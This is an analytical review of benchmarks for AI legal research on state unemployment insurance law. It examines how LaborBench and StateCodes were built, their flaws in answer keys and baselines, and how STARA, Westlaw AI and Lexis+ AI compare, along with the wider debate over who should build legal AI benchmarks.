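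**Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows.** To decide which state's exemptions apply in a bankruptcy, a model has to work out where the person lived during the 730 days before filing. The reasoning models that Servantez and colleagues tested were nearly perfect when the person had lived in one or two places, but their F1 scores fell by at least 0.145 when the person had lived in four. The hardest tasks also required matching each possession to the right exemptions and dividing limited dollar amounts among them. Most survey questions need fewer steps, so scores on the hardest tasks probably understate how well the models would answer them.

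The bankruptcy test was also easier than a real survey because Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that rely on subjective standards, such as whether property is "reasonably necessary", and removed references to outside laws or replaced them with the relevant text. State unemployment codes contain both subjective standards and references to outside laws. California's overpayment waiver, for example, depends on "equity and good conscience".

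None of the three tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on October 1, 2026, includes some of them but covers a broad range of legal tasks, not only statutes. Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6 percent, compared with 86.0 percent for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The small gain could mean that legal reasoning has improved little, or that ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key leave little room above 88 percent. Giving a current model the Kentucky, Iowa and Alaska provisions, with rubrics that define each term, would directly test whether it repeats the mistakes.

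## Turning a manual compilation into a benchmark

Measuring how often systems make errors like those in the last section takes hundreds of questions with trusted answers, and hiring lawyers to answer them for fifty states would cost about as much as doing the survey. Hariri and Ho avoided most of this cost by converting a survey that government lawyers had already finished, the Department of Labor's "Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws," into LaborBench. They also collected the state codes that a system would need to answer the benchmark's questions.

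### The Department of Labor's compilation

The half-dozen lawyers who spend six months on the compilation define the legal questions, identify where states depart from federal law, and update the tables for new legislation, regulations and court decisions. The 2023 edition, which Hariri and Ho used, has about 200 pages and 86 tables in eight chapters. Most tables have 53 rows, one for each unemployment insurance program, and the average table has just over two columns of answers.

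The U.S. Department of Labor wrote the compilation as a reference work, not an answer key. In the preface to the 2021 edition, the department states that the compilation is "not an official interpretation" of state law and refers readers to the statutes and regulations for the full text. It also asks states to report errors and thanks those that supplied corrections, so a table's accuracy depends partly on whether state officials read it.

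Older editions had known gaps. The U.S. Department of Labor (2010) warned that publication deadlines may have kept out some recent changes, including new laws on alternative base periods. A notice in the department's *Comparison of State Unemployment Laws* (2011) refers readers to an errata sheet for two amended chapters, one of them on overpayments. These problems matter less in an annual reference work, where each edition replaces the last, than in a benchmark, which preserves a single edition's answers along with any mistakes.

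The U.S. Department of Labor has also changed what it includes. In 2008, it generally left out official interpretations of state law, but later tables include them, marked with an "I". Hariri and Ho suggest extending LaborBench to other years, and the department's *State Law Information* page archives past editions. Anyone who extends the benchmark will need to separate changes in state law from changes in what the department counts.

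### From tables to questions

The conversion has four steps:

1. **Extract the tables.** Hariri and Ho used optical character recognition, which converts images of pages into text.
2. **Set the footnotes aside.** They removed each footnote from its table cell and stored the text separately as metadata.
3. **Write a template for each column.** The column header becomes a question with a blank for the name of the state.
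4. **Fill in the blank.** Each row supplies a state, and the cell where the row and column meet supplies the answer. The text just before the table usually serves as background for the question.

For example, one table covers income tax withheld from benefits at a worker's request and has a "State Taxes" column. The template for that column is a question about whether a worker can choose to have state income tax withheld in a given state. A table with 53 rows produces 53 versions of this question.

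The result is about 3,700 question-answer pairs. If all 86 tables had 53 rows and two columns, they would have more than 9,000 cells. Some tables are much shorter (one has only two rows), which explains part of the difference, and some columns probably never became questions.

The answers in these pairs can be "yes" or "no", a number, or text, which is the hardest to grade by computer. If the table has "Over $100" and a system answers "more than $100 in a calendar quarter", a program that compares the words will mark a correct answer wrong. Hariri and Ho therefore made a supplement with only yes-or-no questions, keeping the existing ones and adding 1,272 from 20 tables. That number is 24 times 53, which suggests that they asked 24 new questions about each jurisdiction.

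When a column sorts states into categories, the supplement has a separate question for each category. The compilation recognizes four ways to calculate a weekly benefit: from the best quarter, from several quarters, from annual wages or from weekly wages. Wisconsin uses only the best quarter, so its single entry becomes one "yes" and three "no" answers. If the department's lawyers had put Wisconsin in the wrong category, that one mistake would make two of the four answers wrong.

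Afane and colleagues compared systems on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types. Asking all 40 types about each of the fifty states would have produced 2,000 questions, but Michigan, for example, has only 31. This is probably because the original conversion created a question only where a table had a row for the state. An overall score therefore gives more weight to the question types that cover every state, and the scores of two states may be based on different questions.

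### When a missing state becomes a "no"

The table on the definition of "employer" lists only states whose rule differs from FUTA's threshold of $1,500 in a quarter or 20 weeks of employment. To create a question for every state, Hariri and Ho treated each missing state as a "no":

| State | Entry in the department's table | Does the state define "employer" differently from FUTA? |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Not listed | No |
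| Alaska | Any time | Yes |
| Arizona | Not listed | No |
| Arkansas | 1 employee | Yes |
| California | Over $100 | Yes |

Without the missing states, every correct answer would be "yes", and a system could get a perfect score without reading anything. But Hariri and Ho inferred the "no" for Alabama from the absence of an entry; the department's lawyers never wrote it.

The inference appears to be correct for Alabama, because the U.S. Department of Labor's January 2026 summary of state laws lists the federal thresholds for the state. Researchers could confirm or correct the other "no" answers to this question with the edition of the summary closest to January 2023. Most LaborBench questions have no second table to check the answers against.

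The employer table is also unusually well suited to this conversion, because every state must have some threshold and the heading gives the exact rule a state has to depart from to be listed. Other headings in the 2021 edition are less precise. A state might be missing from the table headed "Significant Exclusions from Coverage" because it has no exclusion or because the lawyers considered its exclusion minor.

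Another table lists states that cover nonprofit organizations "with One or More Employees". The related LaborBench question is whether a state covers more nonprofits than federal law, which applies to those with at least four workers. A state with a threshold of two workers would cover more nonprofits than federal law but would not belong in the table. If the 2023 edition kept the heading, LaborBench would have the wrong answer for such a state even though the department's table was accurate.

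In general, a state can be missing from a table for several reasons, and LaborBench treats them all the same way:

| Why the state is missing | Correct answer | LaborBench answer |
|---|---|---|
| It has no such rule | No | No |
| It has a rule that the lawyers considered too minor to list | Depends on the wording of the question | No |
| It adopted the rule after the edition's cutoff date | No for that date, yes later | No |
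| It has the rule, but the lawyers overlooked it | Yes | No |

Afane and colleagues later found many cases in the last row. Such gaps lower the scores of the most thorough systems. Suppose 20 states have a rule and the compilation lists only 18. A system that finds all 20 gets a precision of 0.90, because two of its correct answers count as errors, while a system that misses the same two states as the lawyers gets a perfect score.

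Storing footnotes apart from the answers can cause a different problem. In a table of laws, a footnote often contains the condition or date that limits an entry. For example, the Congressional Research Service noted that authority for New York's self-employment program would expire in December 2023. Without that note, the benchmark has only a "yes" for New York. That is correct for January 2023, but someone who reused the answer a year later would have no warning that it might be out of date. Hariri and Ho kept the footnotes as metadata, so researchers can at least find the answers that have one and check them first.

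### Answers without citations

The department has not released the citations behind its tables, so a program can check whether a system's "yes" or "no" matches them, but not whether the system found the right provision. A system that answers "yes" for Kentucky because it mistook one kind of base period for another gets full credit if Kentucky has the right kind in another section.

For the same reason, Hariri and Ho had to find the relevant law themselves before they could measure how often their search had retrieved it, and they did this for only 30 outputs. If the benchmark had included a citation for every answer, a program could have run the same check on all of it and shown which states and subjects had the most failed searches.

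Hariri and Ho report that the department's staff seem willing to share citations for future editions. The two plan to add those citations to the benchmark where they apply. Afane and colleagues have begun to fill the gap by identifying the statutes behind provisions that the compilation omits.

Citations would solve only part of the problem. The same rule can appear in two sections, so an automatic check might reject a valid citation if the lawyers cited the other section. A correct "no" usually has no provision to cite, so testing whether the system searched well requires a record of what it read.

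### StateCodes and the date of the law

To test systems that search the law, Hariri and Ho also needed the law in a form that a program could use. The existing research collection, the Pile of Law, was a poor fit because it had no state regulations, and it joined state codes together and split the text into 150 equal parts regardless of section boundaries.

Hariri and Ho therefore built StateCodes, which has the statutes of all 50 states and the regulations of 45. They downloaded the text from Justia, a free legal website that gets its regulations from the company Fastcase. They kept each section's place in the code, from the title and chapter down to the section number. The collection is 8.7 gigabytes, and the longest regulation has 609,000 words. Using one publisher meant they didn't have to handle 50 official websites, but any section missing from Justia is also missing from the test.

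For the unemployment questions, the researchers searched only part of this collection. They identified each state's unemployment law by hand, because the names vary (Kansas calls its statute the "Employment Security Act"), and then selected the sections by their web addresses. This makes the search easier, but it can exclude answers found elsewhere in a state's code. For example, a system that searched only Minnesota's main unemployment insurance chapter could not find the state's CLIMB program for entrepreneurs, which is in section 116L.17.

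StateCodes contains the law as of 2023 to match the compilation, so that a system does not lose points for correctly reading a later version.

Even two sources from the same year may differ. The compilation normally describes the law on January 1, while a code labeled "2023" may include amendments from later in the year. For example, the Utah overpayment section that Afane and colleagues reproduce includes changes from the legislature's 2023 session. If a state created an alternative base period that spring, its 2023 code might support a "yes" while the compilation still supported a "no". A careful evaluator would compare the effective dates of recent amendments with the compilation's cutoff before counting the "yes" as an error.

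The problem is greater for commercial products. Westlaw and LexisNexis do not disclose the databases behind their survey tools, but the tools presumably search current law. Afane and colleagues compared the tools' answers with the 2023 compilation, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong if the relevant law had changed since January 2023. The number of such cases is unknown but probably small next to the tools' total errors, since most of these rules change slowly.

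### Other ways to build a benchmark

Some benchmarks list the provisions relevant to each question, so evaluators can score the search separately from the answer. The competition on the Japanese Civil Code, for example, has separate tasks for finding articles and answering questions. STARD, a Chinese dataset, has 1,543 questions from people without legal training, and law students marked the articles needed to answer each one. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) also separates retrieval from reasoning.

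Separating the two kinds of failure matters because they need different remedies. A better model will not help much if it never receives the right section, and changing the search will not help if the model had the section and misread it. LaborBench combines both failures in one score.

Housing Statute QA (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to LaborBench in subject because it covers housing statutes. Afane and colleagues cite it as evidence that standard search methods perform poorly when connecting a question to the relevant passage takes substantial reasoning. For example, the answer to a tenant's question about a locked door might depend on a statute that mentions only "interference with possession".

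The table compares several designs by where their answers come from, what they score and what they leave out.

| Benchmark | Source of the answers | What it scores | Main gap for a fifty-state survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaborBench, yes-or-no questions | Tables by Department of Labor lawyers | One answer for one state | No citations, and many "no" answers are inferred |
| STARA's tests on single codes | Existing lists of crimes, reports and commissions | Provisions or bodies found | Omissions shared by the list and the system |
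| Japanese Civil Code competition | Bar exam questions | Articles found, then "yes" or "no" | One small code |
| STARD | Law students' labels | Articles found | One country's law |
| Vals AI's legal research study | Law firms' model answers | A full written response | Only one fifty-state question |

### The Vals study

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is the only benchmark in the table that compared AI products with practicing lawyers. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss wrote 200 research questions with model answers and sources. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tools except generative AI.

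Lawyers and law librarians then graded the responses without being told who had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent, and clarity and presentation for 10 percent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, compared with 69 percent for the lawyers who answered.

On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, average scores were 14 points lower than on the rest, although ChatGPT's average did not fall. Vals AI singles out fifty-state surveys as a weakness for everyone, but the study had only one such question, about how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance.

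- **Counsel Stack** ran out of time and gave no answer.
- **Alexi** relied on an incomplete summary by someone else and did not search the law of each state.
- **ChatGPT** gave a correct answer but cited only an article on the subject.
- **The lawyers** also answered correctly but cited few authoritative sources. They scored 55 percent.

The lawyers' score shows how much the grading rules matter. A fully accurate answer with no useful citations and average presentation would get 50 points for accuracy, none for sources and 5 for presentation, matching the lawyers' 55. On a yes-or-no benchmark like LaborBench, the same answer would get full marks. The Vals score is more informative for someone who has to rely on a survey, because they would need to research an unsourced answer again.

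Lawyers' average score on the fifty-state survey in this study was materially higher than AI's, as Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports. But the study included only one survey question, and one product failed for technical reasons, so the result cannot support a general conclusion about surveys. The products also answered a single prompt, without a workflow designed to search every state. Vals AI expects such a workflow to do much better.

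The correct answer to the question also changed before the products were tested. The model answer named three states as of March 2025, which were Colorado, Maryland and New York. It noted that Colorado's program would end on July 1, and the products answered during the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT identified two states with laws in effect, which was correct by then, but a program that compared its answer with the number three would have marked it wrong. Graders in the Vals study could depart from a model answer that was incomplete or had minor errors, so a better answer did not have to lose points. Grading this way takes a lot of work, because at least two people had to read every response. It would be hard to do for LaborBench's 1,647 questions and several systems.

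The choice of products also limits the study. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and kept its results private. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will make legal AI look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

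### Who should build and pay for benchmarks

Anyone who builds a benchmark makes choices that can change the result. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from legal AI. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool answered 33 percent of the study's questions with false or unsupported information. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10 percent. Outsiders could not explain the difference, because the company had not published its questions. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised an accuracy above 94 percent, but the test task was to identify whether one court case had expressly overruled another. Simple programs that only count words do almost perfectly on that task.

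Guha and colleagues argue that buyers of legal AI have too little public information about how well the products work. A law firm cannot easily choose between two survey tools, and a court cannot write sensible rules on their use, if nobody has tested them in the open. The researchers see no single institution with the money, expertise and independence to fix this:

| Who builds the benchmark | Advantage | Problem |
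|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money and technical skill | Can choose tests that favor their own products |
| Law firms and other buyers | Know how people use the tools | Gain an edge by keeping results from competitors |
| Academics | Independence and skill in evaluation | Limited money and access to products |
| Government bodies | A duty to serve the public | Little AI expertise or funding |

Journals usually expect academics to publish their data. Publication lets others find mistakes, but developers may then train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A model may later score well because it has memorized the answers.

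Guha and colleagues conclude that the right arrangement depends on the budget. If funding is ample, they think an independent body should run the whole benchmark and repeat it regularly. Their example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested facial recognition systems since 1994 and keeps its test data private so that vendors cannot prepare for it.

With about a tenth of those resources, an organization could coordinate a group of institutions. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would supply money and legal experts, and developers would give technical help. The law firms, however, may favor questions that matter to their own clients and may want to see the results before the public does.

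With a tenth of that amount, the best option is to fund small projects on specific subjects. Guha and colleagues would give priority to tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer, because tenants and unemployed workers, unlike large firms, cannot test the software they use.

The Vals study resembles the middle option and has some of the weaknesses that Guha and colleagues describe. Its questions came from large firms and reflect private practice, which may be why it has only one fifty-state survey. LaborBench is closer to the cheapest option. It covers a subject that matters to people with little money, and it was affordable because the government had already paid for the answers. Guha and colleagues warn that benchmarks made from existing data are often narrow and may not resemble real legal work, and they include the housing benchmark, which several of them helped build. The criticism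 applies less to LaborBench because lawyers do compile fifty-state tables, but it still tests only one area of law.

Independence is a concern for LaborBench too. Daniel Ho of Stanford is an author of LaborBench, STARA, the study that compares STARA with commercial tools, and the article on who should build benchmarks. Academics may have no product to sell, but they still have an interest in their own system doing well. The best safeguard is that Hariri and Ho published the questions and the collection of law, so a group with no connection to STARA can repeat the comparison.

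Open publication also makes memorization more likely, and the department's tables were already online before LaborBench existed. Because the department publishes a new edition each year, researchers could build an annual test from the entries that changed since the previous edition, before the new tables appear in training data. A model that had memorized the old answers would get these entries wrong.

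Each year, the Department of Labor already does the most expensive part of developing a benchmark for state unemployment insurance law, although Guha and colleagues doubt that a federal agency could develop benchmarks for state law. If the department also published its citations and wrote "no" where its lawyers had looked and found nothing, researchers would not have to guess why a state is missing.

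## Comparing systems on LaborBench

Two studies have published scores on LaborBench's yes-or-no questions. Hariri and Ho tested plain RAG with five language models in 2025, and Afane and colleagues tested STARA and the survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis in 2026. STARA scored far higher than the rest. The size of its lead is less certain, because the 2026 study's baselines are inconsistent with its scores and the systems did not all receive the same prompts.

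### Plain RAG in 2025

Hariri and Ho used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. All five date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Each model received up to five sections of a state's unemployment statutes and regulations. The researchers compared BM25 keyword search with searches using embeddings from OpenAI, Google and the open-source E5 family, but ran Claude and Llama only with OpenAI's embeddings.

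They also gave three of the models the questions with no legal text. On average, retrieval raised F1 from 0.481 to 0.665 and accuracy from 0.536 to 0.656. The table shows the three models with Google's search, which had the highest average F1 of the four.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | F1 without search | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.534 | 0.674 | 0.547 | 0.691 |
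| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.564 | 0.716 | 0.179 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.511 | 0.645 | 0.564 | 0.683 |

The highest accuracy of any combination was 0.716 and the highest F1 was 0.691, from two different models. Gemini's F1 without search was low because it answered "no" to almost every question and found only 11 percent of the true "yes" cases. Gemini therefore inflates the average F1 gain from retrieval, which was 0.18, compared with 0.14 for DeepSeek and 0.12 for GPT-4o mini.

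Retrieval helped the models find existing rules more than it helped them avoid reporting nonexistent ones. Average recall rose from 0.515 to 0.806, while precision rose only from 0.452 to 0.567. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning and a citation raised average F1 by less than 0.01.

The choice of search method made little difference. With Gemini answering, accuracy was 0.716 with Google's embeddings, 0.705 with BM25 and 0.699 with OpenAI's embeddings, and the margins of error overlap. Gemini did much worse with E5, at 0.486, but the standard error was about three times as large as the others. An error that large is consistent with a run of only about 150 questions, so the low score is weak evidence against E5.

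The choice of model mattered more, particularly for which kind of error the system made. GPT-4o mini with Google's search found about 90 percent of the true "yes" cases, but only 55 percent of its "yes" answers were correct. Gemini found fewer of those cases, 67 percent, but about two-thirds of its "yes" answers were correct.

Average F1 with retrieval also varied by state, from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas, and the gain from retrieval ranged from 0.05 for California to 0.30 for Idaho. Retrieval tended to help more in states with smaller populations (a correlation of -0.40), possibly because the models had seen more about large states' laws in training. Hariri and Ho tested 2,970 other political and economic variables and found none that reliably predicted the gain. Some of the variation in F1 may be unrelated to the law's difficulty, because F1 tends to be higher where more of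 the correct answers are "yes".

### STARA and the commercial tools

Afane and colleagues used 1,647 questions and treated the DOL compilation as correct. Their results are below, along with the plain RAG scores they took from the earlier paper.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Plain RAG | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
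| Westlaw AI | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

At these accuracies, a fifty-state survey would have about 21 wrong entries from Westlaw, 18 from Lexis+ AI and 8 or 9 from STARA. Some of those entries would count as wrong only because they differ from the compilation. Afane and colleagues revised STARA's accuracy upward to 0.92 after checking its apparent false positives against the statutes, but they did not check the commercial tools' answers as thoroughly.

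The paper describes the plain RAG row as the best model from 2025. In fact, all four figures match the average across Hariri and Ho's runs. This makes STARA's lead look larger than it was:

| Comparison with STARA | Lead in accuracy | Lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average RAG run, as in the table | 17 points | 14 points |
| Best RAG run on each measure | 11 points | 12 points |

A lead of 11 or 12 points is still large, but the systems may have used different answering models as well as different methods. Running plain RAG with STARA's model would have separated the two effects.

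### The same question in three systems

The alternative base period question shows how the three systems differ. The compilation lists 38 states with an alternative base period. If the question covers all fifty states, the results are as follows:

| System | Listed states found | Listed states missed | Other states marked "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 35 | 3 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Westlaw AI | 37 | 1 | 12 | 0.74 |
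| Lexis+ AI | 15 | 23 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Always "yes" | 38 | 0 | 12 | 0.76 |

Westlaw's tool answered that 49 states have an alternative base period. Its only "no" was for South Dakota, which the compilation lists as having one, so the tool did slightly worse than a system that always answers "yes".

Lexis+ AI made the opposite mistake and left out 23 states, more than half of those it should have listed. A worker in one of those states could conclude that recent wages do not count and therefore never apply for benefits.

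STARA missed Arizona, Nevada and Wisconsin, and it added two states that the compilation omits. Wyoming was an error, but Missouri's statute does create an "alternate base period". Lexis+ AI also found Missouri. The paper is inconsistent about whether Westlaw's tool did. In the summary, one of the tool's 12 additions is counted as correct, but in the appendix all 12 are listed as errors, and Missouri is not among the 12 states named.

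Which commercial tool ranks higher depends on how common a rule is. The compilation lists 28 states that let employers make voluntary contributions to lower their tax rate. Westlaw's tool found 24 of them and wrongly added 16 others, while Lexis+ AI found eight and added none. Across fifty states, both would be 60 percent accurate, even though Westlaw's survey lists 40 states and Lexis+ AI's lists eight. STARA also found 24 and wrongly added one, for an accuracy of 90 percent.

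### What the scores have to beat

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a system could do by guessing. Afane and colleagues compare the tools with a system that always answers "yes". They give its F1 as 0.67 in their results table and 0.73 in their text, but neither figure is consistent with the other scores.

The share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", known as the base rate, can be worked out from Westlaw's row. Call the share *p*:

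1. Recall of 0.91 means that the tool's correct "yes" answers make up 0.91*p* of all questions, and its misses make up 0.09*p*.
2. Precision of 0.50 means that it gave as many wrong "yes" answers as correct ones, which adds another 0.91*p*.
3. The misses and the wrong "yes" answers together come to 0.09*p* + 0.91*p* = *p*.
4. Accuracy of 0.58 means that 0.42 of the answers were wrong, so *p* is about 0.42.

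STARA's row also gives 0.42, and the Lexis+ AI row gives 0.43. A separate estimate from STARA's false-positive count gives 0.40. The table below uses 0.41.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", as published in the table | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Always "yes", at a base rate of 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Always "no", at a base rate of 0.41 | 0.59 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

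Always answering "yes" would score the published 0.67 if exactly half of the correct answers were "yes". The 0.73 may come from a mix-up over which answer counts as the target. The paper calls its baseline a majority-class classifier, but the majority answer is "no". If "no" is the target and makes up 58 percent of the answers, always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0.73.

Afane and colleagues report that both commercial tools had a lower F1 than the baseline, but after the correction this is true only of Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI scores 0.41 and Westlaw's tool 0.64, against 0.58 for the corrected baseline. Westlaw's tool still does badly on accuracy. It scores 0.58, about the same as always answering "no" would. Lexis+ AI beats always answering "no" by around five points, and STARA beats it by about 24.

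The 2025 runs had a similar base rate of about 0.42. Without legal text, all three models had lower accuracy than always answering "no" and lower F1 than always answering "yes". Their trained-in knowledge of state unemployment law was therefore of no practical use for these questions.

The most useful figure for someone reading a finished survey is how often each kind of answer, "yes" or "no", is right. The "yes" column below gives the published precision, and the "no" column is calculated from the other scores and the base rate.

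| System | "Yes" answers that are correct | "No" answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the same answer every time | 41% | 59% |
| Westlaw AI | 50% | about 85% |
| Lexis+ AI | 69% | 60 to 65% |
| STARA | 76% | about 90% |

A "yes" from Westlaw's tool is little better than a guess, but its rare "no" answers are usually right. Lexis+ AI is more useful when it answers "yes", since its "no" indicates little more than that it found nothing. A lawyer with access to both could use this pattern to decide which entries to check first, but would still need to check them all because neither tool is accurate enough.

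### STARA's answers, reconstructed

Afane and colleagues do not publish a full count of STARA's right and wrong answers, but most of it can be worked out from three of their figures. STARA's 181 apparent false positives are 24 percent of its "yes" answers, so it gave about 754 "yes" answers, 573 of them correct. Those 573 are 87 percent of the true "yes" cases, so there were about 659 such cases, and STARA missed 86. STARA correctly answered "no" to the other 807 questions.

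| | Compilation has "yes" | Compilation has "no" |
|---|---|---|
| STARA answered "yes" | 573 | 181 |
| STARA answered "no" | 86 | 807 |

These counts are approximate because they are calculated from scores given to two decimal places. They give an accuracy of 0.838, slightly above the published 0.83. Because of rounding, the number of misses could be between about 80 and 92.

In the paper's text, however, Afane and colleagues report 69 misses, which is outside that range and would make recall at least 0.89 and accuracy about 0.85. They do not explain the difference. They attribute 24 of the misses to two questions, on part-time work searches and nonprofit coverage. That is 35 percent of 69 but 28 percent of 86, so more of the misses may lie outside the two questions for which the keyword filters are the main suspected cause.

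The same arithmetic suggests that Westlaw's tool did not answer every question. Its 596 false positives and its published scores fit a total of about 1,560 questions, not 1,647. Afane and colleagues say the tool's character limit kept them from testing some complex questions, which could explain the gap. If they left out the hardest questions, Westlaw's score is somewhat inflated.

### How fair the comparison was

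Westlaw's tool accepts up to 300 characters, while Lexis+ AI accepts up to 5,000. Afane and colleagues gave STARA and Lexis+ AI the benchmark's full background text but shortened it to fit Westlaw's limit. For the question on farm labor, the shortened text included the federal thresholds but did not define farm labor or a farm.

The limit is part of the product, so customers face it too. But Westlaw's tool was tested with less information because of it, and the scores do not show how the tool would have done with the full text. Some of the shortened prompts may have lost little. The short farm prompt, for example, kept the essential instruction to answer "TRUE only if statute differs from the baseline in thresholds or weeks". The limit also cannot explain errors such as citing a rule on child support as authority to collect a food stamp debt.

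One published pair of prompts does not match at all. The paper presents it as two versions of a question on alcohol and drugs:

| System | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|
| STARA and Lexis+ AI | Whether the state has provisions that deal specifically with alcohol, illegal drugs and testing for them |
| Westlaw AI | Whether the state considers employers other than the last one when it disqualifies a worker for gross misconduct |

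This may be only a mistake in preparing the table. If Westlaw's tool did receive the second question, Afane and colleagues scored its answers against the wrong key. One question type covers at most about 50 of the 1,647 questions, so even if all 50 answers were marked wrong for this reason, correcting the scores would raise Westlaw's accuracy by only about three points, to 0.61.

The systems searched different bodies of law, which could favor either side. The commercial tools may lose points for using law newer than the compilation, but they also search regulations, which STARA did not. STARA searched only unemployment law, while the commercial tools sometimes cited statutes on employment discrimination or workers' compensation because the wording was similar. Afane and colleagues report that STARA still found the right unemployment statutes when it searched complete codes, but give no scores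 for that test.

The Lexis+ AI score may also depend on how the researchers used the product. The main test surveyed every state at once, but users can also choose up to three states. Afane and colleagues then used the three-state mode to repeat three questions for eight states each. The questions were whether a state excludes elected officials, National Guard members or people in policymaking positions from unemployment insurance.

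| Excluded group | Answers that changed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1 |
| National Guard members | 7 |
| People in policymaking positions | 4 |

Half of the 24 answers changed. The number of correct answers rose from 16 to 20, so eight of the changes fixed an error and four created one. With so few answers, that split could easily be due to chance and is only weak evidence that the three-state mode is more accurate. The test also does not show whether the mode caused the changes or whether Lexis+ AI would have changed its answers anyway on a second attempt. The inconsistency is a problem in either case, because a lawyer who gets one answer cannot tell whether another query would reverse it.

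Westlaw's tool gave the same answers in both modes, but only because it answered "yes" all 24 times. Seven of those answers were wrong.

The researchers, who include one of STARA's developers, also knew the benchmark's questions when they wrote its keyword filters. The filter for the batch on employers includes "1500", "20000" and "twenty.*week", which come from the federal thresholds in the questions. This is legitimate preparation, because a careful user of STARA would write similar filters for a real survey. But nobody prepared the commercial tools in a comparable way, and their interfaces may not have allowed it.

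These problems seem too small to explain STARA's lead over the commercial tools, 19 points over Lexis+ AI and 25 over Westlaw. Lexis+ AI received the same background text as STARA and still missed 71 percent of the true cases. An independent team could settle the matter by rerunning all three systems on questions that STARA's developers had not seen.

### How the companies responded

Neither company appears to have published a reply to the LaborBench results, but both responded to an earlier Stanford test of their general research tools, and some of their objections are relevant here.

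Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report the results of that test in *Hallucination-Free*. The paper counts an answer as a hallucination if it is false or if it cites a source that does not support it, so an answer can be a hallucination even if every case it cites exists.

The first version caused a dispute over access. As LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused three requests for access to its main AI research tool. The researchers tested its Ask Practical Law AI instead, which answers from a library of how-to guides and checklists. It answered only 18 percent of the questions accurately and declined to answer 62 percent. Thomson Reuters objected that the product was not meant for researching statutes and cases, then gave the researchers access to the right one. According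 to LawNext, the results of the second test were:

| Product | Accurate answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, explained in a reply for Thomson Reuters how the company arrived at its own error rate of about 10 percent. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. He also pointed out that the company tells users in the product to check the answers.

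LexisNexis objected to the study's broad definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate, and that a new version released in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. But LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the first version of the study, in which Lexis+ AI ranked above the Practical Law tool.

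Dahn's point about unusual questions applies less to LaborBench, because both companies advertise fifty-state surveys and the questions come from tables that government lawyers compile for actual use. Thomson Reuters could more reasonably object to the yes-or-no format. Its *Online legal research* describes a survey tool that gives the key differences for each jurisdiction, with links to the sources. A lawyer who uses the tool to collect provisions to read may get more from it than its accuracy of 0.58 suggests. According to the same page, the tool also gives "a clear indication" when a jurisdiction has no relevant law, but it often failed to do so on LaborBench.

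Pfeifer's defense of the citations in Lexis+ AI does not help much with surveys. LexisNexis promises that its linked citations are real, but in the survey errors that Afane and colleagues describe, the tools usually cited real provisions and misread them. Lexis+ AI's main weakness was leaving out states.

His stronger objection is that products change quickly. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the 2024 test covered older products. The same caution now applies to the LaborBench scores.

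### What the products have become

Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal, an AI system that can carry out longer research tasks, in August 2025. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025) describes it alongside Westlaw Advantage, a new version of Westlaw. The next generation of CoCounsel Legal was in early access by June 2026, and KMWorld's *Thomson Reuters launches the next generation of CoCounsel Legal* gives August 2026 as the planned date for general release. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), this version plans its own research, draws on Westlaw and Practical Law, and adapts when it finds new information.

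A system that plans and revises its own search could avoid some of the errors on LaborBench, but there are no public scores to confirm this. In April 2026, according to LLRX, a federal appeals court ruled in *U.S. v. Farris* on a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The authorities in the brief were real, but the court found false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur, but it shows that a product from after the 2024 test could still produce them.

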